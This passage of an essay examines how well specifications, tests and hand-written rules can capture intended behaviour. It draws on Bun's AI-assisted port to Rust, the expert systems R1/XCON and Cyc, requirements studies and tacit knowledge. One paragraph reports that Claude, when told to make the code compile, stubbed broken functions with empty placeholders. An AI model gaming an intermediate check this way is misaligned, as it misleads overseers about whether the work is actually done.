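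Bun's existing test suite was the main test of correctness. The suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests and made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Willison (2026) calls the suite "a crucial enabling factor". Willison also describes a port of the JavaScript engine in the Ladybird browser, whose developers began with self-contained parts that had extensive tests.

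The old code provided a second standard for judging the translation. In a trial run on three files, two reviewing copies of Claude checked that each translation behaved like the original. Sumner also read much of the old and new code side by side.

Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one that the tests missed, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes such checks from the build that users receive, so the program no longer added the file.

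The suite was also occasionally too strict. One test turned a limitation of the old program into a requirement, because it passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

Intermediate goals caused trouble too. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the code to compile, it replaced broken functions with empty placeholders. The compiler correctly accepted them, but Sumner wanted working functions. He told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

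### Requests that come without one

Ports like this are strong evidence that a model can do an enormous amount of work when a program can show it what is still wrong, but much weaker evidence that the model could have decided what Bun should do. Bun's developers made those decisions over about five years and recorded many of them as tests. A request for a new program comes with no such record, and even experienced people tend to leave requirements out.

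Some organisations can use their past cases as a partial substitute. The refund desk could have supervisors confirm or correct the decisions on several hundred old complaints, then use the results to test a new agent. This would work well for common questions that supervisors answer consistently. The test cases wouldn't cover a recalled kettle if the shop had never sold one, and supervisors' decisions about the late birthday present would conflict.

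When a manager asks why customers are leaving, a model could clarify some of the request's wording by asking about disputed cases, such as whether someone who cancelled a subscription but bought a lamp last week counts as having left. The manager can answer that immediately. But the manager can't confirm a sample explanation as easily as a developer can confirm that two short lists share [2, 3], because the manager asked for the report to learn why customers are leaving.

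## Why did hand-coding expert knowledge stall, and does the reason still hold?

Old complaints record what supervisors decided, but often not why. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to write down experts' reasoning too, by building expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually stored as if-then rules, to new cases. Some did very well, such as MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections considerably better than junior doctors (Gryz, 2013, *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*).

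The hard part was getting the specialist's knowledge into the program. In the late 1970s, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, called this the field's bottleneck, and the problem became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck."

### One rule from R1

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers individually, so most orders were unique. Some left out essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program that would catch these mistakes and work out where each part should go. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes building an expert system for the job at Carnegie Mellon University. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

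One of its rules concerns a circuit board that connects several terminals to the computer. Boards plug into slots in a frame called a backplane. The rule applies if

- R1 is currently putting boards into backplanes;
- it has chosen which board to place next;
- that board is a terminal connector of this type;
- the board has no panel space yet;
- R1 knows how many slots the board needs, and of what type;
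- a suitable backplane has enough free slots;
- R1 knows the current load on that backplane; and
- R1 knows where the backplane sits in its box.

R1 then starts checking whether there is panel space for the board.

R1 kept a description of the order and the partly finished layout in its working memory. On each cycle, it found all the rules whose conditions matched this description and applied one. This changed the description, so different rules matched on the next cycle. If two rules matched and one used all the other's facts plus more, R1 chose the more specific one. At the refund desk, a rule about late parcels that are gifts would similarly override "if a parcel is late, refund the postage".

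A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. R1 almost never had to undo a step, because its rules contained enough knowledge to place each part correctly the first time.

### How McDermott got the rules

McDermott began in December 1978 with several days at DEC, two configuration manuals and help from an engineer who had already divided the task into subtasks. After about three person-months he had a 250-rule prototype that could configure simple orders. He guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed.

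For the next five months McDermott gave R1 harder orders and asked DEC's experts to criticize the results. When an expert found a mistake, they discussed what R1 should have done and when. After each discussion, McDermott could usually write one rule to correct the mistake and others that the expert had thought of because of it. By the end of September 1979, R1 had 750 rules. It had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

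The experts could explain a lot when they were shown a mistake, but they were bad at judging when they had explained everything. They swore that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as ordinary code, but the experts were wrong. DEC's product information was also incomplete. No single source contained the eight to ten facts that R1 needed about each of 420 parts, and collecting them took another three person-months.

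### A good test and a bad year

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's configurations of DEC's 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten concerned details finer than DEC's human configurers normally worked out. The experts were extremely impressed, and DEC decided to use R1 in its factories.

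People at DEC expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, data-entry errors, and false alarms. If the first three groups made up three-fifths of the reports, R1 was at fault on about 24% of orders.

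R1 had also made mistakes at a rate of 24% in the test, 12 in 50 orders, so there was little reason to expect better later. McDermott fixed those 12, but this evidently prevented few of the later mistakes. He concluded that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

He was shocked by the complaint that factories couldn't use R1's layouts for incomplete orders, which were about a fifth of the total. R1 added any parts that an order lacked, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factories assembled what they could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1 was doing what its designers had intended, but nobody had told them how the factories handled these orders.

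After a rewrite that removed redundant rules, R1 had about 500 rules in June 1980. By December it had 850.

| Reason for the new rules | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Treating incomplete orders as the factories did | 50 |
| Meeting particular customers' requirements | 100 |
| Planning the layout of cabinets in a room | 100 |
| Filling gaps that the problem reports revealed | 100 |

Only about 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps in what R1 already did. The others let it do more.

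### Maintaining 6,200 rules

Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that when DEC took over R1, its engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system themselves. DEC later set up a training programme, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

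*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Many of the changes must have been needed because DEC kept adding products. Soloway and colleagues considered the system's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly hard to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language to make maintenance easier.

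R1 still seems to have been a good investment. According to a course text from the University of Auckland, it cost DEC many millions of dollars, but the company estimated that it saved around $40 million a year. DEC had reason to report a high figure, but it also kept paying for the system. R1 therefore shows that a company can profitably maintain thousands of rules for one narrow task if it employs permanent staff to do so.

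### Cyc's attempt to write down common sense

An expert system contained no knowledge outside its subject. R1 could place a circuit board but contained nothing about the need for a person to reach the computer. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that this made such systems brittle on problems their builders hadn't foreseen. It also made new knowledge slow to add, because the program had little to connect it to. Their remedy was to spend a decade writing down the general knowledge that all such programs lacked.

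They started from encyclopedia articles but mainly wanted the knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader has it. In one of their examples, a reader is told that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened, and infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To make the same inference, a program needs the knowledge that people must be alive to react to an event, that they react only to events they know about, and that news of famous people spreads.

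Even a simple sentence could be hard to formalize. "Grebes have small wings" might mean that the wings are short in centimetres, small for a water bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe's body. Lenat and colleagues found six readings and gave each its own relation in Cyc's language. In the article they were encoding, the sentence meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds.

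In 1985 each new article required dozens of common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues predicted that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about 0.1 per article, because most of the necessary common sense would already be in the knowledge base. If the rate didn't fall, they said, the people entering articles would have to keep adding common sense themselves, and the knowledge base might need reorganising to stop it from growing explosively.

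Gryz writes that the plan for Cyc was to enter about 100 million assertions by hand, with up to 30 people working at once, and that it had over a million after six years. By 2017, Cyc had about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work.

Cyc had too many assertions for all of them to be true together, so its builders divided them into contexts, which they called microtheories. Assertions within one context had to be consistent, but two contexts could contradict each other. For example, animals could talk in a fable but not in a biology textbook. Many everyday assertions also had exceptions, and Lenat (1995) described his examples as true only by default.

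Lenat remained optimistic about the project. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was reaching "closure" and would soon support language understanding and machine learning, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. Twenty-one years later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. Its practical uses included turning medical researchers' questions into database queries at the Cleveland Clinic.

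Critics thought this was a poor return. Gryz calls the results "rather unimpressive" for the resources spent, and quotes a 2001 description of Cyc as one of the most controversial projects in the history of AI. Cyc's size doesn't settle the dispute, because the 1985 forecast covered only common sense and much of the later growth could have been specialized facts. But Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually learn mainly by reading. It never learned that way on the scale he hoped for, and language models later learned from text without anyone entering assertions by hand.

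### What experts leave out

One explanation for the bottleneck is that some expert knowledge may be tacit, meaning that experts can use it but can't put it fully into words. This wasn't the main difficulty with R1, because the experts could say what they knew once a mistake reminded them of it. Every discussion of a mistake ended with a description of when R1 had gone wrong and what it should have done.

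Language models help considerably with this, because they can draft rules from documents in minutes and invent unusual cases for an expert to judge. Wu, Zheng and colleagues produced their 92 safety rules for household robots in two days by having a model draft them and an expert review them. McDermott needed five months to get from 250 rules to 750, but the comparison overstates the model's advantage, because his 500 additional rules were largely ones that weren't in the manuals. A model given DEC's manuals in 1978 might have written something like his prototype in an afternoon and still needed the same discussions with the experts.

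A model would have had more trouble with the incomplete orders. The configuration experts were not the people who phoned customers, so a model could have interviewed them at length without learning how the factories handled those orders. Somebody had to watch the factories use R1's output to find that out.

### Rules that conflict

A second explanation is that rules interfere with one another as they multiply. Suppose the refund desk has three rules:

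- If a parcel is late, refund the postage.
- If a parcel is late and is a gift, refund the postage and send the recipient a voucher.
- If a parcel is late because the customer gave the wrong address, refund nothing.

A late gift sent to the wrong address matches all three. R1's method of favoring specific rules would eliminate the first but couldn't choose between the other two, because neither uses all the facts that the other uses. The software would have to break the tie some other way, which might be unrelated to what the shop wants.

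A system with 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs of rules that could in principle conflict, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. In R1, most pairs never applied together, because each rule applied during only one part of the task. This probably helps explain why McDermott could add hundreds of rules in 1980 with almost no changes to the existing ones. In larger systems, maintainers often couldn't tell what a rule was for. Yen, Juang and MacGregor's *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* identifies this as a major reason why rules were hard to understand and modify.

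Researchers tried to contain the problem with better structure. One method, ripple-down rules, had its own session at the 2004 Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop, whose proceedings were edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues. A person who sees a wrong answer attaches an exception to the rule that produced it, so the exception can't affect cases that the rule never reached. However, people may have to add the same exception in several places.

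Language models should make this part of the work take much less labor. A model can read 6,200 rules, explain what each one does and list those that a proposed change might affect, which DEC's apprentices needed months to learn to do. It can also do the kind of rewrite that cut R1 from 750 rules to 500, which took four person-months. But models still make mistakes when many rules have to fit together, as the small models did in Oswald and colleagues' planning domains.

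People also have to resolve the conflicts that a model finds. If the late gift matches two incompatible rules, the shop has to decide whether to send that voucher.

### Cases that nobody has seen

R1's first year supports a third explanation, which is that unusual cases never run out. Suppose that 55 different faults remain in a system and that each affects one order in 200, independently of the others. Together they affect

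1 − 0.995⁵⁵ ≈ 24%

of orders. A test on 50 orders has a 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78% chance of missing any particular fault, so it would miss about 43 of the 55. Fixing the other 12 would lower the share of affected orders only to about 19%. The number of faults is invented, but the pattern is close to what DEC saw.

A language-model agent can reason about an unfamiliar order, whereas R1 could only apply the rules it had, so the agent can keep working without a rule for every case. But a written rule base still has the same gaps, and so does any monitor that uses it.

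A model can reduce the number of gaps by proposing cases before they happen. If someone asked it what could go wrong at a refund desk, it would very likely mention product recalls. It is less likely to mention a quirk specific to one company, such as a supplier that uses the same code for two different kettles.

### Whether the rules repay their cost

Economics may explain more of the stall than any of these technical problems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* that excitement about the field had encouraged unrealistic expectations, and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Few projects seem to have got as far as R1. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) described their system in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation.

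R1's task suited the technology unusually well. DEC processed many orders, mistakes were expensive, and experts could agree on whether a layout was right. McDermott also thought he had been lucky to start with the VAX-11/780. DEC's older PDP-11 computers had vaguer constraints and more than ten times as many parts, and he believed DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with them. It also matters how long the rules stay valid. Rules for diagnosing faults in one machine can last as long as the machine, but a system that gives legal advice needs revision whenever the law changes.

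Easier drafting makes smaller projects worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce all the work equally. If all six of DEC's experts worked throughout the 1979 test, they spent about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, checking 50 orders. R1 had taken less than a person-year to build. Even if a model had written the rules, DEC would still have needed that test, and the later problem reports suggest it needed a much larger one. A second model could do some of the checking, but someone would have to find out how often it was right, since the reviewing model that Rosa and colleagues audited was often wrong.

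Language models also reduce the need for complete rule bases, since a company can now give much of the work directly to an agent. The rules still worth writing mostly limit what the agent may do, and there are far fewer of them. Formalizing them can be quick, as it was for *Soteria*, if the policy is already written down and doesn't change. But a shop that changes its suppliers, products and return policy every few months would need someone to keep even a short list of rules up to date.

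## How complete and stable are the specifications that people write?

DEC's factories discovered what they wanted from R1 only after they had it. Software engineers have long argued about whether anyone can fully decide what a program should do before building it. They also have some data on how often people fail to do this, and much of the best data comes from spacecraft projects.

### Building changes the specification

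In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer gave two arguments against the view, common around 1980, that developers should finish the specification before starting on the program.

The available technology may force a change in a specification. For example, a stack is a list in which a program adds and removes items at one end, and its specification usually sets no maximum length. If the programmer stores the stack in a fixed-size array, the specification needs a limit.

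The other argument is that a choice made while building the software may suggest an addition to the specification. Someone writing a text editor's search command may reuse a pattern-matching routine that also accepts wild cards, which are symbols that match any text. The team may then add wild cards to the specification because supporting them takes almost no extra work.

Swartout and Balzer's longer example is the controller for a package router, a machine in which parcels slide through a series of switches into bins. In the ideal specification, every parcel reaches the right bin. But a switch can't move while a parcel is passing through it, so when two parcels slide too close together, one may go the wrong way. The specification then has to include a rule for misrouted parcels, which the ideal version didn't need.

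The refund desk's rules would change in similar ways. "Refunds go back to the card that paid" seems complete until the payment company rejects refunds on purchases more than six months old. And if the agent can interpret photographs, the shop might let customers use one to prove that a lamp arrived broken, instead of posting it back.

Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over the years, argued that what people want from a program can change once they start using it. Some programs only have to satisfy a fixed mathematical statement, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. But a payroll or air-traffic program becomes part of the activity it serves, and people change how they work once they have it. Lehman concluded that its owners must keep adapting it or it will become steadily less satisfactory. Similarly, once customers learn that the refund agent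 pays the postage on any parcel they report as late, more of them may report late parcels. The shop would then want a rule about evidence that it didn't need before.

### What the machine can promise

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers, separated three things that people often mix together in one document. The requirements, R, describe what people want to be true in the world. The specification, S, describes how the machine should behave, using only events that it shares with the world. The assumptions, W, describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Developers should be able to show that

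W ∧ S ⇒ R

One of Jackson and Zave's examples is a turnstile at a zoo, where the requirement is that nobody enters without paying. The turnstile can detect coins and pushes, and it can lock or unlock its barrier, so its specification might be to allow one push per coin. Meeting this specification guarantees the requirement only if visitors can't enter any other way. If a child crawls under the barrier, the turnstile has still met its specification, but someone has entered without paying.

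The table applies the distinction to the refund desk.

| Requirement | Specification for the agent | Assumption that connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the account holder can get a refund | Make no refund before a successful customer lookup | Nobody else can supply the details for the lookup |
| The customer gets the money | Make a refund call that returns a success message | The bank then pays the customer |
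| Nobody is hurt while returning goods | Follow the ordinary returns procedure | The goods are safe to handle and post |

A monitor on the agent's tool calls checks only the middle column. The trace can look correct even when a flatmate collects the refund, the bank rejects the payment, or a customer packs a recalled kettle.

Writing the assumptions down still helps, because it prompts people to check them, which a list of formulas about tool calls wouldn't do. The shop could compare its refund records with its bank statements every week, and ask the buyer who chose the kettle what might make one unsafe to return.

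### Requirements found after launch

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study examined software errors that testers had classified as safety-related in two NASA spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. According to the summary in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), many of these errors came from failures to recognize or understand requirements, and nearly half of those involved missing requirements. Errors at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between software developers and other groups, such as systems engineers. Lutz recommended using formal specification alongside ordinary prose and improving communication between teams.

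*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), a later study by Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski, also covered spacecraft in flight. They classified 463 problem reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, along with the most critical reports from seven spacecraft after launch. The table combines their figures with the exact number of in-flight reports from their earlier paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*.

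| Source of the reports | Reports | Revealed a new requirement | Revealed a misunderstood requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the Mars rovers | 463 | 49 (11%) | 31 (7%) |
| Critical problems on seven spacecraft in flight | 189 | 18 (10%) | 7 (4%) |

Debris temporarily blinded one spacecraft, which then had difficulty determining its position. Engineers added a requirement to handle similar events and uploaded new software. In another case, the software behaved correctly, but people misunderstood it because "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover, the opposite of what most people would expect.

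These percentages are shares of problem reports, so they don't show what share of the requirements was missing. A team that makes fewer programming mistakes would have a higher percentage even if its requirements were no worse. The counts also leave out new requirements that engineers had planned to add for later phases of a mission, so they understate how much the specifications changed.

NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) attributes 40% of 55 major aerospace software failures to absent code, which includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and unanticipated situations. The incidents were chosen for their severity, so they aren't typical of software in general. Still, organisations with expert staff and strong reasons to be careful left things out. A refund desk works in a more familiar environment than a spacecraft does, but it has far less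 money to spend on analysis.

### What companies complain about

Surveys cover more ordinary software, but they record opinions. The Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) project began with a survey that 58 companies in Germany completed. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyses the second round, which covered 228 organisations in ten countries in 2014 and 2015. One person per company, or per business unit in some large companies, chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and marked any that had caused a project to fail.

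| Problem | Among the five most critical | Marked as a cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Requirements too abstract, with several possible interpretations | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 |

Respondents mentioned omissions most often and contradictions least often, though contradictions may either be rare or go unnoticed. However, about half of those who chose changing requirements blamed them for a failure, compared with about two-fifths of those who chose omissions.

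None of this gives the rate of change that researchers on requirements volatility usually want, which is the number of requirements added, changed or removed in a period, divided by the total. The annual turnover of XCON's rules comes close, but it describes only one system, which dealt with a growing product catalogue. Rates from different projects are also hard to compare, because one team may write a single requirement where another writes ten.

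The Standish Group's CHAOS reports, which began in 1994, are a more famous source of figures on failed projects and their causes. Méndez Fernández and colleagues say that serious design flaws undermine the reports' results. The best-known criticism, by Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef in 2010, concerns the definition of success. Standish counted a project as fully successful only if it met its original estimates of time, cost and features. That mostly measures how well people forecast, and a company can improve its score by padding its estimates. Standish also didn't publish the data needed to check its figures.

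The definition is especially unhelpful here because a team that drops a feature after discovering halfway through that nobody wants it would count as having fallen short, even though it has improved its specification. The reports therefore can't show how much harm incomplete requirements do, so their percentages are best left out of the argument.

### Which faults a formal language can expose

Contradictions are the easiest faults for a program to find. Suppose the shop learns about recalls and adds a rule that the customer must get a refund for a recalled item and must never post it back. It forgets about its old rule that no refund happens before the item comes back. For a single order, the two rules are

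recalled → (F refund ∧ G ¬returned)

¬refund W returned

A program can build an automaton for both rules together and search for a trace that the automaton accepts. It will find many, because an ordinary order can satisfy both rules. If the program also requires that the item is recalled, no trace satisfies both. A good checker therefore has to test the rules under each condition they mention.

Translating a sentence into logic removes structural ambiguity, because a formula has only one meaning. In the Dagstuhl report discussed below, Zave remarks that a well-formed formal model can't be ambiguous. But a reader can still misunderstand the words used as propositions. A formula containing `deploy` would be exact and would still mislead the same spacecraft operator. The logic also can't show whether the translator chose the meaning that the manager intended.

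A program can detect only some of the omissions in a specification. If the vocabulary contains "late", "gift" and "wrong address", the program can list all eight combinations and mark those without a rule, but it can't list combinations involving "recalled" if nobody has added that term. It can also test the specification against altered outputs, as the experiments on program contracts did.

Change over time is hardest to detect from the specification alone, because an outdated formula works the same way it did when it was correct. Once someone proposes a new version, a program can compare the old and new automata and produce a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. A manager could review that trace before approving the change. The shop can also monitor some of its written assumptions, such as how long the bank takes to pay.

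### Specifications for coding agents

Since 2025 many developers have gone back to writing specifications, this time for coding agents. In "spec-driven development", the specification comes before the code and is supposed to guide it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro use a series of documents, typically a specification of the intended behaviour, a design or plan, and a list of tasks. These documents are mostly ordinary prose, so an agent can read them directly, but a program can't check code against them unless someone also writes tests or contracts.

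For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all first added in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and examined Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Practitioners agreed that a specification should record intent, but many also included implementation details, which may help the agent at first but become wrong when the code next changes. People used spec-driven development mainly for new features. They reported that it made agents more reliable but that they spent more time on planning and review.

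The user may not write much of the specification. In Spec Kit, the agent drafts it from a short description and the developer reviews it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders. Across the projects, students added 14% of specifications in the same commit as the code they described. Students may have written these specifications first, but the record gives no evidence that they guided the code.

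There is little evidence on results. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which promotes the method, cites controlled studies with error reductions of "up to 50%", which is a maximum rather than an average. Agarwal and colleagues found that evaluations rarely went beyond the authors' own projects. The other studies they list include one that covered four projects and one that covered a course with 14 students.

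*CodeSpec* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using specifications that a program can execute. Five agent designs used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to add features to existing software. The CodeSpec design fully solved 28 of 200 tasks, while the others solved 18 to 26, and it cost slightly more per task. On a 100-task version, it had the highest average pass rate but fully solved only 17 tasks, while a simpler design called Mini-SWE-Agent solved 24. The designs differed in more than their specifications, so CodeSpec's small advantage on the larger set may have another cause.

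A benchmark task also ends when the feature is finished, so it can't show whether the documents stay accurate. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) argues that they often become outdated because developers update the code and put off updating the specification. The tests still pass, so nothing warns the next agent that the document is out of date. This account is plausible, but it isn't based on measurement. Agarwal and colleagues' participants mostly described checking the specification against the code when a change was completed, not afterwards, which would let such gaps grow unnoticed.

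A better study would take specifications from projects that are a year old, turn each statement about behaviour into a test, and count how many tests the current program fails. Someone would have to decide whether each failure was due to a bug in the code or an outdated statement in the specification.

### The researchers' own list of difficulties

In September 2025, specialists in software engineering and formal methods met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss how people produce specifications. Their report, *Specification Engineering*, edited by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, notes that researchers have studied how to write and maintain specifications much less than how to use them. The participants couldn't agree on what counts as a specification. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, while others would include almost anything a project produces,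 even code. They discussed properties such as formality and readability instead.

They had no shared definition of a good specification either. Checking that a specification matches the real world, which they called validation, is rarely taught and often depends on the field. It can also take a lot of work. Zave reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks is there only for validation.

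Specifications can also be hard to read. Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin tested how well 181 people understood logical formulas, and found that removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. The identity rule, (¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund, is very short but has two negations. A manager who has to approve it might find it easier to understand an example of a session that it forbids.

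The participants also worried about how to combine small specifications into large ones and keep them correct as systems change. Michael Whalen of Amazon Web Services, which may be the largest user of automated reasoning, called proofs that span several of its services a grand challenge.

Language models could help with much of this work, but the participants wanted people to validate the results. One group thought domain experts could use language models to suggest failures they had overlooked, but called it a bad idea for non-experts to build a domain model this way, because they couldn't judge the output. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described giving people and AI agents the same task, designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but settled details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. The people kept reformulating the problem before they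 formalized it. He questioned the assumption that the original requirements contain all the information a formal version needs. Swartout and Balzer had made a similar argument 43 years earlier. The drone results were preliminary, and newer agents may do better.

### Does this matter if revision is cheap?

An incomplete specification can still be useful if people can revise it quickly. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that specifying a program before building it works largely because developers think carefully about the problem twice. Building a prototype first has the same advantage. Rayside, Milicevic and colleagues argued in *Agile Specifications* that limited technology, more than any deep disagreement, separates formal methods from the agile style of frequent small revisions. They proposed a system that could run programs that mix ordinary instructions with specification statements.

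Coding agents strengthen this reply, since they can build a prototype in an hour and update a document in minutes. But Berry and Wing's explanation also suggests that if a student types "you can write the spec" and the agent then writes the code too, the student may never think carefully about the problem.

Cheap revision also doesn't pay for harm that happens before anyone notices the gap. Suppose each affected case causes harm h, and somebody recognizes the problem in any given case with probability q. On average it takes 1/q affected cases before someone notices, so the expected cost of the gap is

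h/q + c

where c is the cost of the revision. If a missing rule underpays postage by $6 and half of the affected customers complain, the expected harm is only $12. For that rule, it's sensible to wait for complaints. Now suppose that only one in 200 customers with a recalled kettle tells the shop about a melting handle. The shop would ask an average of 200 people to pack a dangerous appliance before it learned that it needed a new rule. An agent that cuts c from a week's work to ten minutes does nothing about those 200.

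The reply worked well for Bun's regressions, because people usually have reason to complain about a faulty program. It also worked for the spacecraft blinded by debris, but only because it survived long enough to receive new software. An O'Reilly essay on specifications for agents warns of a less visible case, in which an agent faithfully follows a flawed specification and the result passes every check. The essay therefore recommends reviewing the specification before building from it, for example by having a second agent look for ways to meet the written criteria while defeating their purpose.

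Revising a specification is also more useful when the work is repeated. A corrected refund rule can improve thousands of later cases, but a manager who asks why customers are leaving may need only one report. If the request omits customers who left without complaining, the manager can correct it in a minute, but only if they notice the omission before acting on the report.

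## Is most valued work tacit, and would that stop it from being specified?

A manager who notices that a request left something out can usually fix it by adding a sentence. But some philosophers argue that part of what people know can never be put into words. If most valuable work depends on that knowledge, better tools and more patience would not be enough to specify that work.

### Knowing without telling

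Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made this idea famous. *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains that someone can ride a bicycle well without knowing how they keep their balance, or while being wrong about it. Cyclists rely on many small muscle movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and ride worse if they attend to the movements instead. Recognition works in a similar way. British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could build a likeness, yet a witness might fail to recognize a genuine photograph of a man and then pick him out of an identity parade. The sentence people usually quote, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Polanyi's later book, *The Tacit Dimension*.

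Polanyi's claim about tacit knowledge concerns what the person with the knowledge can say. He accepted that a study of a cyclist's movements might reveal how they balance. He also cited experiments in which participants saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. Participants learned to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. Anyone could observe the shock syllables once somebody had identified them.

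Polanyi also made a stronger claim, that instructions always leave a gap for the learner to bridge. To define a word for an object, people eventually have to point at examples, and the learner has to work out what the examples have in common. The same is true of `verified` in the refund desk's identity rule, since no formula can explain all its own terms. But this gap affects arithmetic as much as kindness, so it can't explain why kindness is so much harder to specify.

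### Jobs that resisted programming

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing a program for it, but people can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognize a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph without knowing what rules they follow. Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox".

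On this account, computers replaced people in bookkeeping and clerical work, which follow explicit procedures, and left two very different kinds of work. Professional and managerial work typically needs problem-solving, intuition and persuasion, while jobs such as cleaning and home care need people to adapt to their surroundings and deal with others in person. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while jobs at both ends of the pay scale grew. Autor adds that trade, weaker unions and other changes contributed to these trends, so the figures don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

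### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says his earlier writing mixed up three kinds of knowledge, which are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. The refund-desk examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Why nobody has stated it | Example | Could somebody state it? |
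|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | It is a secret, or nobody realized that the listener needed it | One supplier uses the same code for two kettles | Yes, a bit at a time |
| Somatic | The body does it without the person knowing how | Packing a fragile lamp by feel | Yes, in principle |
| Collective | It belongs to a society and changes with it | What customers now regard as a polite refusal | Not as far as Collins can foresee |

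Most of what DEC's experts had failed to tell McDermott about configuring computers was relational knowledge, because they could explain it as soon as a mistake reminded them. Collective knowledge is harder to specify. Collins's example, quoted by the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), is language, which no individual controls and whose rules keep changing with its speakers. Collins also argues that, in Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle, balancing takes somatic knowledge but riding in traffic takes collective knowledge of how other road users behave.

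Some sociologists doubt that collective tacit knowledge exists. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from one another, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. If Turner is right, knowledge of polite refusals is spread across many individuals, and a researcher could study it much like any other habit, though it would still change while the researcher was writing it down.

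### Judgment without a rulebook

Two philosophers went further and argued that rules cannot capture good judgment. Hubert Dreyfus predicted in 1972 that AI built from symbols and rules would fail. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), his reason was that skilled performance depends on know-how that comes from having a body and being in a situation. John McDowell made a related argument about virtue.

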